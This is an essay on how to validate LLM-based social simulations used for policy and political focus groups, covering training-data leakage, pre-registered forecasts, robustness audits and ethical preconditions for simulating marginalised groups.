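A simulation of a new policy always produces a forecast, so whoever commissioned it needs a way to tell good forecasts from bad ones. The weakest test is whether the simulated people seem plausible to readers. Reproducing known social patterns is harder, and predicting the effects of past policies whose results can't be in the model's training data is harder still. The most demanding test is a prediction that researchers register before the policy takes effect.

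### Plausible behaviour and familiar patterns

Simulation studies have mostly relied on the easier tests. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025), the journal version of their review, classified how 35 studies with interacting LLM agents checked their results. Twenty-two relied mainly on subjective assessments, including 15 that used nothing else. The judges were often the researchers, online workers or another language model. Language models tend to rate their own output more favourably, and untrained people struggle to tell model output from human writing. Statistical comparisons show that simulated conversations are longer, more polite and more articulate than real ones, even when readers find them believable.

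Simulated tenants might talk about rent exactly as real tenants do and still move house twice as often. Larooij and Törnberg therefore want the test to match the purpose of the simulation. For example, a study of how a platform's algorithm affects its users should compare what simulated and real users share, since a realistic writing style is little evidence that the simulation gets those effects right.

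Reproducing a known pattern is somewhat better evidence. Simulations have produced echo chambers and the friendship paradox, in which most people have fewer friends than their friends do. But several mechanisms can produce the same pattern, as with the segregated neighbourhoods in Schelling's model, and a language model's training data usually include descriptions of the pattern.

### Leakage from training data

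Leakage means the training data contain the answers to a test. Removing exact copies doesn't solve the problem. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) notes that paraphrased or translated copies can escape the filters and still raise scores. It cites audits that found leakage levels from 1% to 45% in popular question-answering tests.

A dispute about one experiment shows how hard leakage is to rule out. Randomly paired language models each chose a word from a list, gaining points for a match and losing points for a mismatch. Populations of models settled on a single word, although nothing in the program coordinated them. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models may have reproduced the known outcome of a well-known game. When they showed a model the instructions, it identified a coordination game and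 predicted rapid agreement. They also pointed out that after a match, both models kept only the matching word, which by itself pushes them towards agreement.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), who ran the experiment, answer in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that every word earned the same points, so the models could not have learned from the literature which one would win. Small groups of agents that stuck to a different word could also overturn an established one, which would not have happened if the models had merely learned to repeat the winning word.

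This reply is convincing about which word wins, but less so about why populations agree at all, since the rule about matching words may explain much of the agreement. The experiment also shows only how groups of models behave, and groups of people may behave differently. Flint Ashery and colleagues concede that leakage is a problem in other games. In their informal tests of the ultimatum game, most models' answers cited the existing literature as the basis for their choices. Someone testing a policy simulation should therefore look for cases that the literature doesn't settle.

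### Past policies and registered predictions

For past policies, researchers can limit leakage by checking dates. Suppose a city capped rents in March 2026 and published the results in September. Training data that end in January can't contain those results, but data that run to October might. Researchers also need to check the documents in the prompt, because a web page may show its original date even if it was edited later. Copies archived before the decision avoid this problem. An agent with access to a search engine could also look up the results.

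Neither PolicyCast nor the simulation of Covid-19 rules in the United Arab Emirates meets this standard. The test that used a pre-pandemic version of GPT-3 to predict how American parties would divide over Covid policy meets it, but that test was about opinions, not the effects of a policy.

Each new model also makes some test cases unusable, because its training data run to a later date. Researchers can then wait for new outcomes or test an older model, but the older model's record may not carry over to the newer one.

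Checking a simulation's ranking of two policies is harder than checking its forecast for one. Suppose a simulation predicts that rent vouchers will house 300 people and extra shelter staff will house 250. The city chooses the vouchers, and they house 290. The voucher forecast was good, but the ranking remains untested because nobody knows whether the staff would have housed 250 people or 350. A city can test the ranking by assigning the two policies to districts at random and comparing the difference in results with the forecast. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) therefore goes too far in arguing that ordinary tests of predictive accuracy don't work because the result of the rejected policy is never observed.

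Registering a prediction in advance prevents leakage and stops researchers from choosing the settings that best fit the outcome. Verasight's Senate forecasts met this standard for an election. A policy's results may take years, and by then the developer will probably have replaced the model. Researchers can shorten the wait by also predicting early results, such as how many tenants apply for a voucher in the first three months.

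One success is weak evidence. Someone who guesses at random which of two policies will do better has a 19% chance of being right at least four times out of five, and a 5% chance of being right at least eight times out of ten.

### Robustness audits

A forecast is unreliable if it depends on details of the simulation that should not matter, and researchers can test for this before comparing the forecast with reality. In most of the studies that Larooij and Törnberg reviewed, researchers ran their simulation only once, so they could not have detected the problem. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* that researchers should vary the set-up systematically and claim no more than the results support.

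They demonstrate the problem with a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, run 30 times in each condition. Every agent's persona described the same strategic player who wants to maximise their payoff, but it was written as a paragraph of prose, a bulleted list or a table. When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, the cooperation rate was 76 percentage points lower with the bulleted list than with the prose.

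When the opponent always cooperated, agents with the table earned 2 points more per round than agents with the prose. Cooperating earns 3 points against this opponent and defecting earns 5, so 2 points is the largest possible difference. The agents with the table must therefore have defected in almost every round, and those with the prose in almost none.

The effect also depended on the model. Changing the format shifted cooperation by about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2. A researcher who had tested only DeepSeek would have concluded that the format didn't matter. Describing the game in moral terms also raised cooperation, but changing how the prompt presented earlier rounds had little effect.

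Some changes to a simulation should alter its result. In a second simulation, 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation posted and replied on a social network for 15 rounds. When the starting network had slightly more links between like-minded agents, the share of interaction within the same camp rose from 46% to 54%. Ye and colleagues rightly treat this differently from the effect of a persona's format, because writing a persona as a table corresponds to nothing in society. Real networks do differ in how many like-minded people they connect, so the result shows where a claim about echo chambers might hold.

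An audit can't show that a forecast is correct. An agent that defected in every round, whatever the format, would pass and still be a bad model of people. But a forecast that fails an audit isn't worth comparing with reality until someone has found out why it failed.

Audits can also be expensive. Larooij and Törnberg consider a simulation in which 100 agents each interact ten times per step for 100 steps, which takes 100,000 calls to a model. At June 2025 prices, one run cost about $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model and $100 with GPT-4.1. They estimate that a test they call modest, with 1,000 runs that vary only two settings, would cost half a million dollars with GPT-4.1, but at $100 a run it would cost $100,000. Ye and colleagues respond to the objection about cost by arguing that weaker claims need smaller audits. A researcher looking for ideas need only check that a result doesn't come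 from a single prompt, model or run, whereas a recommendation to a government needs the most thorough audit.

### When policy A wins six times out of ten

Suppose the city audits its comparison of vouchers (policy A) with shelter staff (policy B). It uses two models, two wordings of the policies and two sets of personas, one from a survey and one from the census. It also tries listing the policies in reverse order. These are the extra people housed under A compared with B, averaged over enough runs that chance hardly matters:

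| Set-up | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Official wording, survey personas | +50 | +5 |
| Official wording, census personas | +30 | −15 |
| Plain wording, survey personas | +45 | −10 |
| Plain wording, census personas | +25 | −35 |
| Official wording, reverse order, survey personas | +20 | −25 |

The top left cell is the original forecast, in which A won clearly, but A wins in only six of the ten variants. The city can report that the ranking depends on the set-up, and mainly on the model, since A wins all five variants with Model 1 but only one of the five with Model 2. It can also report that A does worse with the census personas in every comparison.

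The city can't report a 60% probability that A is better, because somebody chose the ten variants and they aren't a random sample of anything. By adding variants, the city would learn more about the models but nothing about vouchers, and A's share of wins could still change. If the city added five more variants of Model 1 and A won them all, the share would rise to 11 out of 15, or 73%. If it instead added five variants of Model 2 and A lost them all, the share would fall to 40%.

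Even ten wins out of ten would not make A certain to be better, because the variants can share a mistake. For example, both models might leave out the many landlords who refuse tenants with vouchers. To estimate the probability that A is better, the city would need a record of earlier forecasts and their outcomes. If the same ten variants had split six to four on each of 50 earlier pairs of policies, and the policy with six wins had turned out better in 27 of them, 54% would be a reasonable estimate for another six-to-four split.

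The disagreement is still useful if the city can trace it to an assumption. Model 1 might assume that most eligible tenants apply for a voucher, while Model 2 assumes that few do. The city could then learn more by offering vouchers to 100 tenants and counting the applications than by running another hundred simulations.

### Matching the use to the evidence

How much evidence a simulation needs depends on what happens if it is wrong:

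| Use | Cost of an error | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Finding overlooked options | Time spent on a bad idea | A person's judgement of each idea |
| Piloting a questionnaire | Confusing questions remain | A small pilot with people |
| Estimating public support | Officials misread the public | Human answers to the same question |
| Choosing a policy | People lose homes or money | Good predictions for similar policies, an audit and preferably a real trial |

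Finding options is the safest use of a simulation because an official can judge each suggestion on its merits, although the simulation can't show that the list is complete. Testing a questionnaire on simulated respondents can reveal questions that contradict themselves. It may miss questions that confuse real people, since digital twins showed far more factual knowledge than the people they represented.

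The tests and corrections already described apply to forecasts of public support. Choosing a policy requires the most validation because a forecast of support does not predict the policy's effects. For example, a popular rent cap could still reduce the number of homes for rent.

Officials have to decide with or without a simulation, so the simulation should be judged against the evidence they would otherwise use, not against perfection. A city with no data and a deadline next week might reasonably give a well-audited simulation some weight, but it should prefer a policy it can reverse.

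### Better predictions or wider exploration

Some researchers think that predicting policy effects is the wrong goal. Chen (2026), in *Human-Simulation Interaction*, argues that simulations should help policymakers explore a problem. Older agent-based models encouraged exploration because users could change a rule, run the model many times and see when the outcome changed. Schelling's model was valuable even though it made no predictions about any particular city. With language models, users tend to pose a scenario and wait for an answer, as they would with a chatbot, which Chen calls the crystal-ball metaphor.

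The argument draws on Steve Bankes's 1993 distinction between consolidative and exploratory models. A consolidative model combines what people already know into one stand-in for the real system. An exploratory model is for cases where many models are plausible and the user wants to know which conclusions hold across them. Chen places most social policy in the exploratory group because people disagree about what the problem is as well as how to solve it. In the homelessness study, for example, the policy ranking depended partly on which needs the simulation counted, and a more accurate forecast would not settle which needs should count.

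Researchers who seek better predictions, such as Park and colleagues with their interview-based twins, can reply that exploration needs accuracy too. Chen treats differences between runs as a signal of what might happen. But a 76-point difference caused by the format of a persona is not evidence about society, and a policymaker who explored that simulation would be studying the quirks of GPT-5.2. Chen acknowledges that exploration can produce false confidence as easily as insight, and that language models hide the link between assumption and outcome that made older models informative.

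Exploration also doesn't remove the need to predict. A city that picks vouchers over shelter staff is predicting that vouchers will do more good, even if no one writes down a number. Chen claims that better accuracy can't resolve distrust that comes from treating the simulation as an oracle. That seems too pessimistic, because a simulation with a long record of correct registered predictions would deserve trust on similar questions.

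At present, though, the case for exploration is stronger. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that simulations may be most productive in the early stages of developing a theory, and Anthis and colleagues, who are more optimistic, also recommend them for pilots and exploratory work. They mostly disagree about what simulations could become. An exploratory study still needs an audit so that its users know which differences to ignore.

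### Three preconditions for simulating people

Even an accurate simulation can be used to do harm. Luo, Arora and Guirado imagine a simulation of how immigrants respond to policy, which a government could use to improve their access to housing and healthcare or to find the most effective way to deport them. They propose three preconditions for using such simulations in policy.

Nobody should treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical results. If police have searched one district more than others, a simulation calibrated on arrests will predict more crime there, and the forecast will make the effects of past policing look like a fact about the residents. Later models may then use that forecast as a baseline. Luo and colleagues would therefore allow simulations of behaviour by race, income, immigration status or disability to play a significant role only if the communities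 help produce the calibration data, and developers check the results against the communities' own experience and disclose which differences the model can't capture.

If a city can't meet these conditions, it has to leave the group out of the simulation and say so prominently. Leaving them out could harm the people the rule is meant to protect. For example, a forecast for vouchers that excluded disabled tenants might miss that few of the available flats have lifts. The city would have to study those tenants in another way, such as by interviewing them, or it would be neglecting them. Luo and colleagues also go too far when they write that no independent ground truth exists for such groups. Old records may be biased, but researchers can observe whether a tenant with a voucher finds a flat.

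The second precondition is that the people being simulated take part. They should help choose the scenarios and outcomes before anyone builds the model, and be able to challenge how the results are interpreted afterwards. This could improve accuracy as well as fairness. For example, homeless people in Barcelona might have asked why the simulated city had no action for living in a home.

Participation takes time and money, however, and low cost is one of the main reasons to use simulation. Someone also has to decide who speaks for a group whose members disagree. Some groups would even benefit from a wrong forecast, such as landlords when the simulation is about how they would evade a rent cap. A sensible response is to hear these groups without giving them a veto, and to require more participation when a decision affects people more. People can also be wrong about their own future behaviour,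 so a divergence between the model and a community's reports is better treated as a reason to collect more data. Luo and colleagues instead treat any such divergence as a failure of the model.

The third precondition is accountability. The official record should show who commissioned the simulation, who chose the scenarios and who validated the results. Whoever commissioned the simulation should not control its validation, and the people affected need a formal way to contest the simulation and its use. Luo and colleagues point out that American anti-discrimination law requires a decision traceable to an identifiable actor. If an agency, a vendor and a minister can each blame the others, people harmed by the decision have nobody to hold responsible.

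This precondition is the easiest to defend, because a government should meet it for a consultant's report too. Small cities may struggle to pay for independent validation, but they could share the cost of a validator. If a vendor refuses to reveal its prompts, a city can decline to buy the forecast.

All three preconditions depend on goodwill. Luo and colleagues think that even voluntary guidelines could have an effect because few people build or use these simulations yet. That may work for well-meaning agencies, but a government planning mass deportations would be very unlikely to invite immigrants to help design the simulation. Preventing such uses would require laws that bind governments, or developers who refuse to supply those governments.

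### Simulated focus groups for political parties

Political parties have long used focus groups, in which six to ten people discuss an issue or a message. *Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for when simulated participants may replace real ones. The rules depend on the purpose of the group, how serious a mistake would be and how closely the simulation is tied to data about real voters.

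A party that wants to learn how people form and defend their views together needs a human group, even when the stakes are low. Simulated participants tend to become agreeable, lose their assigned personality and leave out minority views. In an experiment that Novelli and colleagues cite, simulated participants also repeated themselves and soon stopped producing new insights. Claudio Novelli says in an interview for *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) that outliers matter in politics because they can change other people's minds.

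If the party only wants to compare messages, simulation is acceptable within limits. For internal brainstorming, even invented personas will do. When the results affect real but reversible decisions, the personas should be based on voter data, preferably with a human check. Before paying for advertising or targeting voters, the party needs evidence from real people. Novelli gives whether to enter an alliance as an example of a decision too risky to base on a simulated group.

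Novelli and colleagues illustrate the rules with an imaginary campaign that is choosing between three messages, A, B and C. The simulation ranks A first and B second, and finds little interest in C. Live groups respond most strongly to B and raise doubts about A that had not come up in the simulation. The campaign chooses B, simulates attacks on it, revises it and tests it on people again.

The example, meant to show the method working, also exposes a weakness. The simulation ranked A and B in the wrong order, so it may have been wrong about C too, and the live groups apparently never saw C. Using a simulation to discard options is riskier than using it to add them, because nobody finds out if the best option was discarded. A campaign could reduce this risk by including a randomly chosen rejected option in each round of live groups and counting how often it does well.

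The rules also put too much weight on a simulation's inputs. The digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested used more than 500 answers per person and still estimated averages poorly. However much voter data a tool contains, a party should ask how well it has predicted real reactions to earlier messages. Live groups are limited too, because three sessions involve at most about 30 people, who are not a random sample. A party about to spend millions on a message would do better to test it in a randomised experiment.

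Novelli and colleagues are more persuasive about what happens inside a party. Factions could keep commissioning simulations until one supports their position, which is far cheaper than doing the same with live groups. Novelli and colleagues propose that the team that commissions a simulation should not interpret it. They also expect strategists under pressure to choose simulations, which take hours, over live groups, which take weeks. After several campaigns, the party may have few people left who can tell polite agreement from real enthusiasm, and it can't rebuild that skill in the middle of an election.

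In the same interview, Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns at Syracuse University, raises a concern that these rules don't address. Politicians help decide which issues the public thinks about. If they learn what the public thinks from a model and repeat it to voters, public debate could end up being based on opinions that nobody originally held. A party can contribute to this even if it follows every rule for its own focus groups, and later polls might seem to confirm the simulation.
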